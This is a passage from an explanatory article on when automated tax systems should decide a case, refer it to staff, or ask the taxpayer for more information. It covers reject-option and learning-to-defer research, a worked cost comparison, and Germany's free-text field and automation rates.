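# Keeping a human in the loop in automated tax decisions: when to refer a case to staff and when to ask the taxpayer for more information

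## What an automated tax decision is and where people enter it

An automated tax decision is a decision with legal effect, such as an income tax assessment or a penalty for late filing, that software issues without an official examining the individual case. Such decisions are routine. The Canada Revenue Agency processes most income tax returns without a manual review, according to its *How tax returns are selected for review*. For each case, the software can issue the decision, pass the case to an official, or ask the taxpayer for more information. The phrase "human in the loop" covers any arrangement that brings a person into this process. An official may look at the case before there is a decision, approve a decision that the software has drafted, or see the case only after the taxpayer complains. The person brought in may also be the taxpayer, who often has facts that the authority lacks.

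*Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration* (Nathwani, 2024), a discussion paper for the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, uses a wider definition. It includes any decision or process that technology carries out wholly or partly without human intervention, even if an official reviews the output afterwards, so a risk score read by an auditor would count. The narrower definition covers only decisions that take effect before anyone has looked at them. These are the decisions for which it matters most whether the system decides the case, refers it to staff or asks the taxpayer for more information.

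### One return, from filing to objection

Suppose that a nurse in Canada files her income tax return in March. She reports her salary and some bank interest, and she claims the cost of moving to another city for a new job. Canada uses self-assessment, which the Canada Revenue Agency's *Review of your tax return* describes as a system in which individuals report their own income, claim their own deductions and work out what they owe. She therefore enters the figures herself, which is now normal well beyond Canada. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveys tax authorities, and its *Tax Administration 2025* reports that taxpayers filed close to 90% of personal income tax returns electronically in 2023. No clerk types in the figures on these returns, so staff don't have that chance to notice anything odd.

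Most of the 54 tax administrations covered by the OECD's *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives* can offer many individual taxpayers a completely prefilled return. The taxpayer then only has to check the return and correct any errors, and the outcome depends heavily on what the authority does when the taxpayer does not answer a draft assessment or a request for information. It may treat the draft as correct, refuse the deduction, or keep the refund.

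After a return is filed, the authority's computers match it against third-party data, which is information about the taxpayer reported by employers, banks, other agencies and the like. Owens, Stern and colleagues, in *AI Governance and Taxpayers' Rights in a Digital Age*, cite an OECD figure from 2023 that about 95% of administrations use analytical tools on electronic data from third parties. If the nurse's employer and bank have reported the same amounts as she has, her return passes. A program then applies the rates, thresholds and credits to her figures. This step is arithmetic, so involving an official would not improve the result and could introduce mistakes.

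Her return also goes through a risk filter, a set of rules or a statistical model that picks out cases for checking. The Canada Revenue Agency screens all returns and says it may select one because of a mismatch with third-party data, the type of deduction or credit, or the taxpayer's compliance history, or by chance. A Canadian tax adviser told the personal finance magazine MoneySense, in *Did the CRA flag your tax return for review?*, that moving expenses are among the claims that can prompt a review. So the filter may stop the nurse's return even though every figure in it is right. A correct return or valid claim flagged as suspect is called a false positive.

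An official can enter the process at this point, before any decision. A referral takes the case out of automatic processing and gives it to an official to decide. The authority can instead send the taxpayer an information request, which asks for facts or documents, before or after it decides. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Responding to us*, the agency first tries to verify the claim from what it has on file, and if that is not enough, it contacts the taxpayer by telephone or in writing. She must then send her receipts by the deadline in the letter. About three million Canadians receive a review letter every year, according to MoneySense, citing the agency's website.

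An information request involves the taxpayer but not necessarily an official. Software can generate the letter, and an official may first read the file when the reply arrives. Even when a case is referred to staff, software still has some influence over which official reads it. The OECD's *AI in Government* includes grouping similar cases and distributing them among staff in its list of current uses of AI.

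A person can also enter during the decision, by approving it. For example, the software drafts an assessment that disallows the moving expenses, and an official has to sign it before it goes out. If she signs without opening the file, nobody has examined the individual case, and the decision is as automated as it would have been without her signature. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this a practical risk. Review can also fail when the official opens the file but cannot follow the software's reasons. Guglyuvatyy (2025) argues in *Balancing innovation and integrity* that review protects taxpayers only if officials can interpret the output and override it. The same paper reports that the Australian Taxation Office formally keeps human oversight of decisions that go against the taxpayer, but has acknowledged that its staff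 are becoming less able to explain what its models produce.

The notice of assessment gives the decision its legal effect. Authorities like to report their automation rate, the share of cases that they decide with no official involved. This rate does not measure how many of the decisions were right, and it can depend on when the cases are counted, as the Canadian timetable shows. GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, a Canadian financial education site, puts the reviews that precede the notice between February and July. Two other programmes start only after the notice: a second round of checks on deductions and credits, usually between June and November, and the comparison with third-party data, usually between September and March. The nurse may therefore get her assessment in April with no official involved, then a letter about her moving expenses in October, so her case would count as automated in April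 but not at Christmas.

After the notice, she can object by asking the authority to reconsider. If that fails, she can appeal to a court or tribunal. To bring in a person at this stage, she has to spot the mistake, know that she may object, and do so before the deadline. De la Feria and Grau Ruiz (2022), in *The Robotisation of Tax Administration*, add that people tend to trust machine decisions more than human ones and so hesitate longer before challenging them. They give no count of tax objections to show how large the effect is, but if they are right, a low number of objections is weak evidence that the assessments were correct.

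### Fixed rules, learned models and discretion

This sequence uses two kinds of software. As Nathwani understands it, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, automates decisions mostly with conventional programs, in which a programmer writes down each input and the outcome that follows from it. In one of his examples, roughly, if a taxpayer who has to file a return has not filed it by 31 January 2025, the program charges £100 and posts a notice to the taxpayer's account. Anyone who can read the code can see why the penalty arose.

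Developers set an objective for a learned model and train it on past data instead of writing out its rules. Nobody could write a complete list of conditions of the form "if the taxpayer has done X, this is evasion", because there are too many possible signs and most of them are innocent in some contexts. In supervised training, people first label the examples, for instance as returns that turned out to be right or wrong, and the model learns patterns that link a return's contents to its label. It then gives each new return a score. Researchers at the University of Antwerp describe how officials use such scores to choose whom to audit and how to treat each taxpayer. A high score for the nurse means that returns resembling hers have often been wrong, but it does not establish that hers is.

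The other distinction is between decisions that the law settles once the facts are clear and decisions that leave discretion, the legal room for an official to weigh circumstances. Nathwani finds both in one section of the British Taxes Management Act 1970, which allows HMRC to correct an obvious arithmetic slip in a return and allows an officer to amend a return where the officer has "reason to believe" that something in it is incorrect. Penalties can involve both. Someone who fails to tell HMRC that they are liable to tax owes a penalty that the law sets as a fixed proportion of the revenue at risk, but HMRC must reduce the penalty to reflect the quality of any disclosure the person has made, and there is no formula for judging that quality.

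Coded rules suit the fixed decisions but fail for decisions that involve real discretion, because programmers would have to list in advance every circumstance that might count, along with its weight in every combination with the others. As Nathwani points out, the program cannot take into account a fact that falls outside the inputs they coded for.

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues against letting a learned model exercise discretion, even though such a model can cope with combinations of facts that no programmer foresaw. In this account, individual justice means assessing a case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them, and only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. A model that learns from past cases can only generalise from them. One can object that officials generalise too, and that taxpayers have a fair claim to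 the same treatment as others in the same position. But this objection works best for salaries and bank interest, where nobody needs individual justice. Laws that require officials to weigh circumstances are written on the assumption that the circumstances may be new.

For now the question is mostly about the future. Tax authorities have not yet applied AI extensively to making decisions, Guglyuvatyy writes, and the learned models sit mainly in the risk filter, where they influence who gets a letter. (Several legal systems also limit which decisions software may issue alone.)

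### Five ways for a case to be hard

A case that the software should not simply decide can be hard for quite different reasons, and the reason determines whom to bring in.

Sometimes a fact is missing, as when the nurse claims her moving costs but leaves out the date she started the new job. Software can detect the empty box, and she can fill it in within a minute. Referring the case to an official wouldn't help, because the official doesn't have the date either and would have to write to her anyway.

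Sometimes the data conflict. For example, a taxpayer reports a salary of $58,000, but her employer has reported $62,000. If she mistyped, she can correct the figure herself. If the employer has put a colleague's bonus on her record, she can say so, but she doesn't control the record and may be unable to prove it wrong. An official then has to contact the employer. When data conflict, it therefore makes sense to ask the taxpayer first and refer the case to staff if her answer doesn't settle it.

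More receipts from the taxpayer cannot resolve a dispute over what the law means. Suppose a graphic designer deducts the fee for a course in animation. She and the tax authority agree on what she paid and what she learned, but disagree on whether the law allows a deduction for training that opens up a new line of business. The software cannot resolve the dispute either, because it always applies the reading the authority has coded. The case needs an official who can reconsider that reading, and after that perhaps a judge.

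Other decisions apply a standard, such as the "reasonable excuse" that releases a British taxpayer from a late-filing penalty. If a man files three weeks late because he was nursing his dying mother, only he can supply the facts, but someone else has to judge whether they amount to a reasonable excuse. If the tax authority asks him for his reasons and then lets software sort the answers by keyword, it has collected the facts without judging whether they excuse the delay.

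The last kind is a circumstance that no form asks about. For example, a bank reports interest on an account in a woman's name, but her former husband opened the account and kept the money. The return has a box for the amount of interest but none for these facts, so she copies the bank's figure and her return matches the third-party data. The case looks easy, but it is harder to catch than the others because an empty box or a mismatch can trigger a letter or a referral, and this return has neither. Only she can raise the point, and she may not realise that it matters. If she does raise it, an official has to decide its legal effect. She therefore needs a way to volunteer information that nobody requested, and a person has to read it.

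### Why authorities automate, and what rigidity costs

Falling staff numbers give tax authorities a strong reason to automate easy cases. In the OECD survey of 58 jurisdictions, 60% of administrations report having fewer staff, and the population and labour force for each full-time employee grew by about 15% on average between 2014 and 2023. Experienced officials, who are needed for hard cases, are also becoming scarcer. On average, 28% of staff are 55 or older, and the share with less than five years of service has risen by 7.4 percentage points since 2014.

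Consistency is a good argument for automating tax decisions. A program gives the same result for the same inputs, while two officials with the same file can reach different results. De la Feria and Grau Ruiz cite evidence that such unwanted variation is pervasive in administrative decisions. They add that AI can reduce opportunities for corruption and, with careful design, counteract human bias. But a program also applies errors consistently. If a programmer misreads a rule, the mistake affects everyone with the same facts at once, rather than only the people whose files one official handles.

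The share of tax administrations using AI, in the broad sense, rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, with another 24% introducing it, according to the OECD. These are the latest survey figures, and the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning*, published in April 2026, also relies on data for 2023. It identifies the detection of fraud and evasion as the strongest area of use, with risk assessment another large one. The 69% therefore mostly reflects the use of AI to find cases to check, and doesn't measure how many administrations let a model make decisions.

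De la Feria and Grau Ruiz describe how budget pressure led tax authorities to enforce selectively, with maximising revenue as the sole criterion. A filter built to that criterion is not designed to pick out the woman who paid tax on her former husband's interest.

Rigid automated decisions harm people like her, who may pay tax they do not owe, wait for a refund they need, or spend their evenings assembling documents for an objection. Someone with an accountant will manage, but de la Feria and Grau Ruiz write that a fully automated administration can be dehumanising for the elderly, people who cannot afford digital services, and people who lack the language skills to use them. Referring every case to staff would avoid these harms but give officials more cases than they could handle. Questioning every taxpayer would shift the work onto millions of people whose returns were right. The authority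 therefore has to weigh the harm of a wrong decision against the time that officials and taxpayers would spend preventing it.

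## When to decide, refer or ask: the calculation

To choose between deciding a case, referring it and asking the taxpayer, a tax authority can estimate the average cost of each option and take the cheapest. This average, called the expected cost, is what the authority and the taxpayer are certain to spend, plus each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose an authority receives claims for moving expenses like the nurse's, a wrong decision costs €400, and the software errs with probability p. Letting the software decide then has an expected cost of €400p, which is €20 if p is 5% and €100 if p is 25%. All the figures in this example are invented to show how the best choice changes with the assumptions.

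### Chow's rule

The oldest part of the calculation comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading as a statistical decision problem and gave weights to errors, correct readings and rejections. A rejection here means that the machine gives no answer, not that anyone refuses a claim. Chow's rule, named after a later paper from 1970, sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for a rejection at a smaller constant, c. The machine finds the most likely answer and gives it only if its probability of being wrong is at most c.

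With c at 0.2, for example, the machine answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and gives no answer in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 88% and 96% both lead to "yes", so the estimates need to be accurate only near the thresholds.

Suppose reviewing a claim costs the invented authority €30 in staff time. If officials never made mistakes, c would be 30/400, or 7.5%, and the software should decide every claim where its chance of error is lower.

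*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a model can be unreliable on a case. One is ambiguity, where the recorded facts fit more than one answer. The other is novelty, where the case is too unlike the training data. Ambiguity can come from a missing fact, and more training data of the same kind will not resolve it. If the nurse leaves out the date she started her new job, thousands of other claims without a date can only show how often such claims are wrong. Novelty is harder to notice. Many common models, such as decision trees, learn only how the facts in a return relate to the outcome, so they cannot detect unfamiliar returns. They may give a very strange return a confident score, so the authority needs a separate check for unusual cases.

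Chow's rule also doesn't specify where a rejected case should go. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists a human expert, a more powerful model and further data collection as options. For a tax authority, deciding where to send the case is most of the difficulty, because a staff review and a letter to the taxpayer cost different amounts and fix different problems.

### Learning to defer

Officials also make mistakes, and more on some kinds of claim than on others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed a method called learning to defer. The system estimates how likely the software and the human reviewer are each to be wrong on a case, and hands the case over only if doing so lowers the expected loss. They prove that rejection with a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule, is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.

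In one example from Madras and colleagues, a model is bad at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma, a skin cancer, but the doctor is even worse. The model should then make the prediction despite its uncertainty. The same would apply to a tax authority whose software often made mistakes on foreign pensions if its officials made even more. By the same reasoning, if reviewers treat one group of people unfairly, a less biased model should refer that group's cases less often. Madras and colleagues tested this on partly synthetic data with simulated reviewers, because records of real decisions were hard to get, so the tests give little indication of how large the gain would be in a real office.

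*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if errors by software and people are equally serious and consultation costs nothing, the best rule is to refer a case when the official is at least as likely as the software to be right. Mozannar and Sontag also recommend training the model and the referral rule together, because a simple model that cannot handle every kind of case does better if it concentrates on the ones that people get wrong.

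In the invented authority, officials make the wrong decision on 5% of the claims they review. A referral therefore costs €30 plus 5% of €400, or €50. The software should now decide claims itself up to p = 12.5%, instead of the 7.5% that would apply if officials made no errors.

The flat 5% is a simplification, because the choice of cases to refer can affect how well people review them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first tested three standard deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up only 3.21% of the training images. When the software referred about a tenth of all images, that tenth included between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. They then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Those whose images came overwhelmingly from one class were less accurate on that class than those who saw a more balanced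 mix. Exploratory evidence suggests that the most likely explanation is that people expect variety and start to doubt correct answers when the same one keeps coming up.

Sorting galaxies is a long way from reading tax files, and the participants were not experts, so the size of the effect won't carry over. But it is a good reason not to measure officials' error rate on a random sample of claims and then assume the same rate for the claims that the software refers. (Evidence on how well real reviewers perform comes later, with the Dutch childcare benefit cases.)

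### The value of an answer

Asking the taxpayer, unlike referring the case to staff, can add a fact to the file. The standard argument for asking rests on the value of information, an idea from decision theory. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, while *Value of Information* (2026) traces it to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. Both 2026 papers are about software assistants that can question their users, but the argument is general. One first works out the expected result of acting now. One then finds the best decision for each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The question's value is the improvement of this average over the result of acting now, and the question is worth asking if its value exceeds its cost.

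A question therefore has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same decision. If the nurse can deduct her costs whether she moved 60 or 600 kilometres, there is no point in asking how far she moved, even if the distance is very uncertain.

Asking for a missing fact can sometimes improve accuracy when referring the case cannot. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two yes-or-no facts and a different outcome for each of the four combinations. The software sees one fact and a human expert sees the other. Each can rule out two outcomes but has to guess between the remaining two, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing which of them decides can do better. If the expert passes on the missing fact instead of giving a verdict, the software is right every time. The paper's main example is a doctor who has heard the patient's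 history. In tax, the taxpayer often has the missing fact, as with the nurse's starting date.

Pugnana and colleagues also work out which cases to ask about when the number of questions is limited. They choose the cases where an answer would reduce the expected loss most, which may not be those with the highest p. For example, a letter to the taxpayer helps more when a claim has a 15% chance of error because a date is missing than when it has a 30% chance because the law is in dispute.

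Before writing to anyone, an authority can search its own records, as the Canada Revenue Agency does. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) supports this when many tasks compete for one person's attention, because a search leaves that person free for the others. It also notes that a failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point asking is better.

### The three options compared

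A letter from the invented authority costs €12, including the taxpayer's time as well as the authority's. Of the recipients, 60% reply, which cuts the error rate on their claims to 4%. The other 40% do not reply, and the software decides their claims with the same probability of error, p, as before. The expected cost of asking has three parts: €12 for the letter, 60% × 4% × €400 = €9.60 for errors that remain after a reply, and 40% × €400p = €160p for errors among those who don't reply. The total expected cost is €21.60 + €160p.

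| Chance that the software errs (p) | Decide | Ask | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €20.00 | €29.60 | €50.00 |
| 12% | €48.00 | €40.80 | €50.00 |
| 25% | €100.00 | €61.60 | €50.00 |

Deciding is cheapest when p is below 9%, where €400p equals €21.60 + €160p. Asking is cheapest from 9% to 17.75%, and referral is cheapest above that. At p = 12%, sending a letter prevents errors worth €19.20 on average (60% × 8% × €400), which is more than the €12 the letter costs. At high values of p, asking costs more than referral because people who don't reply still face the software's full error rate.

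The band in which asking is best depends on the share of people who reply. If fewer than about 35% reply, asking is never the best option, and the authority should decide claims up to 12.5% and refer the rest.

It depends even more on what the authority does when the taxpayer doesn't answer. Suppose it refuses all of these claims, and half of them were valid. Errors among the silent then cost 40% × 50% × €400 = €80, regardless of p, which brings the cost of asking to €101.60. That is more than twice the cost of a referral, so asking is never best, even though the letter and the response rate are the same.

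Half is a harsh assumption. Asking would become cheaper than referral again if the authority wrongly refused fewer than 17.75% of the taxpayers who did not reply. Default judgments, which courts can enter against people who do not respond to a claim, offer a rough comparison. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 such judgments in Californian debt cases. The audit found that 32% had defects that required amendment, 10% had inconsistencies that required a smaller judgment, and 4% had defects so serious that there should have been no judgment. The auditors could find only what the case files showed. Some debtors may have had a good defence that never reached the file, so 4% probably underestimates how many should have won.

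The authority can also ask first and refer the case to an official only if the taxpayer doesn't reply. This costs €12 + €9.60 + 40% × €50 = €41.60 at any value of p, which is less than the €50 for referring every case immediately. The authority should then ask whenever p is at least 9%. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the software should decide the case when p is at most 12.5%, and an official should decide it when p is higher. Cases referred this way take longer, because the authority has to wait for a reply before sending them to an official. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) analyses a related approach, in which the system chooses the reviewer and the extra information together. A reviewer who would do badly with the original file may be the best choice once the receipts are added.

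### When officials are busy

The €30 for a review covers an official's time on the claim, but in the filing season that time also keeps other claims waiting. If this delay adds €20 per review, it raises the total cost of a referral to €70 and the upper limit of the asking band from 17.75% to 30.25%. A claim with a 25% chance of error would go to an official in a quiet month, but in the filing season the taxpayer gets a letter asking for more information. The lower limit stays at 9% because scarce staff time doesn't affect the comparison between deciding and asking.

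Early work on deferral mostly ignored queues. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) added them to the calculation for content moderation, where software and people share the job of finding harmful posts. Its rule weighs the expected loss from relying on the software's prediction against the extra congestion one more post causes for human reviewers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold for deferring that changes from case to case with the backlog and the time remaining. It tests this method on medical and mathematical questions answered by a language model. On the medical questions, taking account of the queue made no difference while the experts kept up, but became essential once cases piled up.

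An authority with enough officials for the year may still have far too few in the weeks after the filing deadline. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum number of cases for each reviewer in each period, because balancing work over a month is different from balancing it every day.

Congestion can also make reviews worse. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), when reviewer time is scarcer, a case needs a higher probability of error to be worth reviewing, and the cases above that threshold get less time. If hurried officials got 10% of claims wrong instead of 5%, the extra errors alone would add another €20 to the cost of a referral. A moving threshold is also hard to defend to taxpayers, because two people with identical returns could be treated differently if one filed in a busier week. The €400 figure does not account for this.

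### Where the calculation goes wrong

All these thresholds assume that p is calibrated, meaning that about 8 in 100 claims given an 8% chance of error turn out to be wrong. If 14 in 100 are wrong, the software still decides these claims, at an expected cost of €56 each, when asking would have cost €44. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for the different classes. Separate thresholds can help when the errors follow a pattern that someone has identified.

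To estimate the software's accuracy, the authority needs to know the correct answers, which it mostly has for claims that somebody has checked. Saketos and colleagues point out that if early results overstate the software's accuracy on one kind of case, the system stops referring such cases and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. They therefore use a deliberately pessimistic estimate until enough reviews have come back. However, they assume that the experts are always right, which tax officials are not. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) relies on random audits instead, and leaves cases with human analysts where the audits do not yet support automation.

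The audits may have to be large. *VERA-8B* (2026) presents a model that assesses audit risk in company filings. The model handled 258 of 310 test filings without manual review and got about five of them (1.94%) wrong, but the calibration evidence was too weak to meet the developers' own standard for certifying the system.

The calculation also adds together costs that fall on different people. Suppose the authority bears €2 of the €12 cost of a letter and the other €10 is the taxpayer's time. An authority that counted only its own €2 would start asking at about 4.8% instead of 9%, and keep asking up to 24%. It would send many letters that cost taxpayers more than they saved anyone. The €400 is also only the average harm from a wrong decision. For someone who needs a refund to pay the rent, the harm might be €800, and the software should then stop deciding at 6.5%. The example also treats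 wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly allowing one as equally bad, though only the refusal takes money from someone entitled to it.

Silence is not random, either. Some people never get the letter, cannot read it or are too ill to deal with it, and their claims may be the ones that the software handles badly. Suppose p is 15% overall, but 25% among those who stay silent and about 8% among those who reply. If the software's decision stands when someone does not reply, asking costs €61.60, compared with €60 for deciding without asking and €45.60 for asking if silence were random. The replies come mostly from people whose claims the software would have got right anyway, so they no longer prevent enough errors to pay for the letter. Some people may also stay silent because they know their claim is bad, and refusing them does less harm. An authority can find out why people stay silent by following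 up a random sample of those who did not reply.

Better estimates cannot account for circumstances that nobody has recorded. The woman who pays tax on interest that her former husband kept, for example, has a return that matches the bank's report. Suppose that 1% of matching returns are wrong for reasons like hers, and that the software assigns a 1% chance of error to all of them. It is then perfectly calibrated. Deciding costs €4 a return, asking €23.20 and referring €50, so the software decides. That is the right choice on average, but it leaves her paying tax on interest that her former husband kept.

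A lower threshold would not single out her return, because nothing in the data separates it from the other 99. A threshold low enough to stop hers would stop all of them. A novelty check would not help either, because her return looks ordinary. An official reading the same file would see the same match. If the tax office wrote to ask her about the amount of interest, she could truthfully confirm it.

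In research on deferral, the reviewer usually has the information that the software lacks. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021), the human experts see facts about each case that the system doesn't, and the system has to predict where the experts will do better from the recorded facts alone. Mozannar and Sontag likewise say it is hard to identify when to defer without access to what the expert knows. In the interest case, only the taxpayer has extra facts. One way to get them to an official is a free-text field on the return that takes the case out of automatic processing when she fills it in.

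## Germany: risk filters and a free-text field that brings in an official

German income tax returns have included a free-text field since the 2017 tax year, as the tax advisers Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys explain in *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?* (2025). When a taxpayer fills it in, the return leaves fully automated processing and an official has to deal with it. Parliament introduced the field through the Taxation Modernisation Act of July 2016, which took effect on 1 January 2017. The same act allowed software to issue tax assessments with no official involved and set minimum conditions for risk filters. In its bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag (the federal parliament), the government warned that without new rules the tax administration might become unable to carry out its duties as the constitution requires.

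### What the Fiscal Code requires

The act amended the Abgabenordnung (AO), or Fiscal Code, which governs German tax procedure. Its § 155(4), reproduced in Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*, lets tax offices assess a tax by software alone unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The software uses the information the office already holds and what the taxpayer has declared. Tax offices can also correct, change and cancel assessments this way. Because no person makes the decision, § 155(4) treats it as complete when the computer finishes processing.

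Under § 150(7), a return that could lead to such an assessment must give the taxpayer a place for information that, in her own view, calls for an official. § 155(4) lists an entry there as a reason for an official to handle the case. She doesn't first have to persuade the tax office that her reason is good. With a field like this, the woman who paid tax on her former husband's interest could have had an official handle the return, even though nothing in it would have triggered the filter.

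The filter, called a "risk management system" in the English translation of the code hosted by the legal database company juris, gauges whether a return needs further investigation. Section 88(5) sets four minimum conditions for it. Officials must fully review a sufficient number of randomly selected cases, review the cases that the filter sorts out, and be able to pick cases themselves. The authority must also regularly check whether the system works as intended.

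Random selection is the most effective check on the filter because it also includes returns that the filter would have let through. But the code does not specify how many are sufficient, and it directs authorities to consider cost-effectiveness.

The right to pick cases lets officials use knowledge that is not yet in the data. For example, an official may know that a local employer went bankrupt in the autumn and that its last wage reports are unreliable. She can then select its former employees' returns for review, even if the filter has passed them all.

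These rules rest on an older duty in § 88(1), which obliges the authorities to investigate the facts of each case themselves, including facts that favour the taxpayer. § 88(2) lets them consider general experience and cost when they decide how far to investigate. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a chapter in the book *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describes the filter as a way to uphold this duty once software decides cases. On this view, the authority still investigates every return, but for most returns the investigation could be a program check that finds no reason to look further.

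### Two returns through the system

Suppose a bus driver in Erfurt files his return through ELSTER, the tax authorities' online filing system. He has one job, his employer has reported the same salary as he has, and he claims the cost of driving to the depot. He leaves the free-text field empty. The filter flags nothing, the random draw does not select his return, and no official picks his case. The software calculates his tax and issues the assessment.

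Nobody contacts him before the assessment arrives. Under § 91, an authority should let people comment on the relevant facts before it issues a decision affecting their rights, especially if it plans to depart significantly from their return to their disadvantage. It can skip this step where it follows the taxpayer's own figures, as it does here. A hearing may also be unnecessary under § 91 where the authority issues decisions with automated systems. As worded, this exception could cover an automated assessment that rejects part of a return. A taxpayer in that position has some protection under § 126. If the authority left out a hearing that it should have held, and she missed the deadline for objecting as a result, the delay does not count as her fault.

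The second return comes from the graphic designer who wants to deduct the fee for an animation course. Suppose she knows that the tax administration does not accept this kind of deduction but believes it has misread the law. The fee fits into the box for work expenses, but there it would look like any other course fee, so she writes two sentences in the free-text field about what the course was for and why she thinks the fee is deductible.

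The software can still check her salary and do the arithmetic, but it may no longer decide on the fee by itself. An official reads the note and may ask her for the course programme. If the official intends to refuse the deduction because of facts that differ from those she declared, she should have a chance to comment on them first. Under § 88(2), the taxpayer's submissions do not bind the authority, so she has no right to a favourable answer.

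The official can check the course fee and leave the rest of the return to the software, because in the German text an entry in the free-text field is a reason for human handling only to the extent of the information the taxpayer has provided there. *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*, the Thüringer Finanzministerium's annual report on the state's tax offices, likewise describes limiting staff work to checks on particular points.

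### When to use the field

According to the form, taxpayers should fill in the field if they have further facts to report, or facts that differ from the entries in the return. That excludes much of what a careful person might want to add. For example, if the bus driver writes "receipts available on request", he gives the tax office no information it needs, but his return may now wait for an official.

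One could argue that such a remark is not the kind of information § 150(7) is meant to cover, so the software may ignore it. But then something would have to sort useful notes from useless ones, and a program that looked for keywords might discard the unusual explanations the field exists to collect. Sending every entry to an official is safer, although needless entries then take up staff time.

A taxpayer who writes a needless note waits longer for an assessment. In Thuringia, an employee's assessment took 41.4 days on average in 2025, almost six days longer than the year before. The ministry does not give separate averages for automated and staff-handled returns, so the extra wait for someone who uses the free-text field is unknown. An official who opens the return may also notice something else in it. This is a risk only if the other entry is wrong or doubtful, but it may deter some people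 from using the field.

Leaving the field empty can be more serious. Zumwinkel and colleagues, who advise clients at the accounting firm PwC, write that taxpayers must provide additional information if they can see that automatic processing would otherwise produce a wrong assessment. Their example is a taxpayer who takes a different legal view from the administration, as the graphic designer does. If she enters the fee without explaining her view, her return may count as incomplete, which can have consequences under tax law or even criminal law.

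She doesn't have to use the field. She could explain her view in a covering letter, although the advisers recommend at least mentioning the letter in the field, particularly where the law requires electronic filing. If the tax office already has a complete and comprehensible disclosure and she can prove it, she need not repeat the facts in the return. In short, the advisers recommend using the field when the assessment would probably be wrong without an explanation. Their firm sells help with such cases, so the advice may be on the cautious side, and a court might disagree about when an explanation is needed.

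This duty is easiest to meet for people who know the law well enough to see the problem. The graphic designer knows the administration disagrees with her, but the woman with her former husband's interest may not realise that she has anything to explain.

Tax offices could help by explaining the field when they explain automated processing. In December 2025, members of the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg asked the finance ministry whether taxpayers could get a person to intervene. The ministry's reply appears in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026). It says that the tax offices' websites inform taxpayers about data processing, that taxpayers keep their rights to information and to object, and that the law does not provide for consent. The ministry did not mention the free-text field, although it was the most direct answer to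 the question. (It did cite Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions.)

### How many returns software decides alone

The automation rate is called the *Autofallquote* in German. Baden-Württemberg's ministry defines it as the share of all cases that software processed completely, because the filter found no reason for an official to handle them. The years below are generally those in which the offices processed the returns. In Thuringia, for example, the cases handled in 2025 were mostly for the tax years 2023 and 2024.

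| Income tax cases decided with no official | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.9% | 14.3% | 16.7% | – |
| Baden-Württemberg | 12.61% | 12.88% | 15.93% | 18% |
| Berlin | 20.23% | 21.37% | 25.34% | – |
| Thuringia, employees | – | – | – | about 38% |
| Thuringia, other individuals | – | – | – | about 12% |

The national figures come from the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). The government gave no breakdown by state because it may not publish one without the states' consent. Some state figures are available in the states' own publications. Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* gives that state's rates for 2022 to 2024 and reports 4.69 million completed income tax cases in 2024. Software alone decided 15.93% of those cases, or about 750,000.

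Berlin has the longest series, published in Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025), a written answer to a member of the city's parliament. The rate rose every year, from 4.35% in 2016 to 25.34% in 2024. It also varied a lot between offices. In 2024 it was 32.92% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf, 19.78% in Zehlendorf and 0.31% at a new office called Berlin International.

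Thuringia's figures suggest one reason for such differences. Its "other individuals" include traders, the self-employed, farmers and landlords, whose returns usually cover more than a salary and a few expenses. Across both groups, software decided roughly 28% of the cases. If each group's rate stayed the same, the overall rate would be 25% in a district where employees made up half the cases and about 33% in one where they made up 80%. An office can therefore have a low rate simply because its taxpayers have complicated affairs. Comparisons between states also need to be adjusted for the mix of taxpayers, but the published totals for Berlin and Baden-Württemberg do not allow this.

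### Why most returns still reach staff

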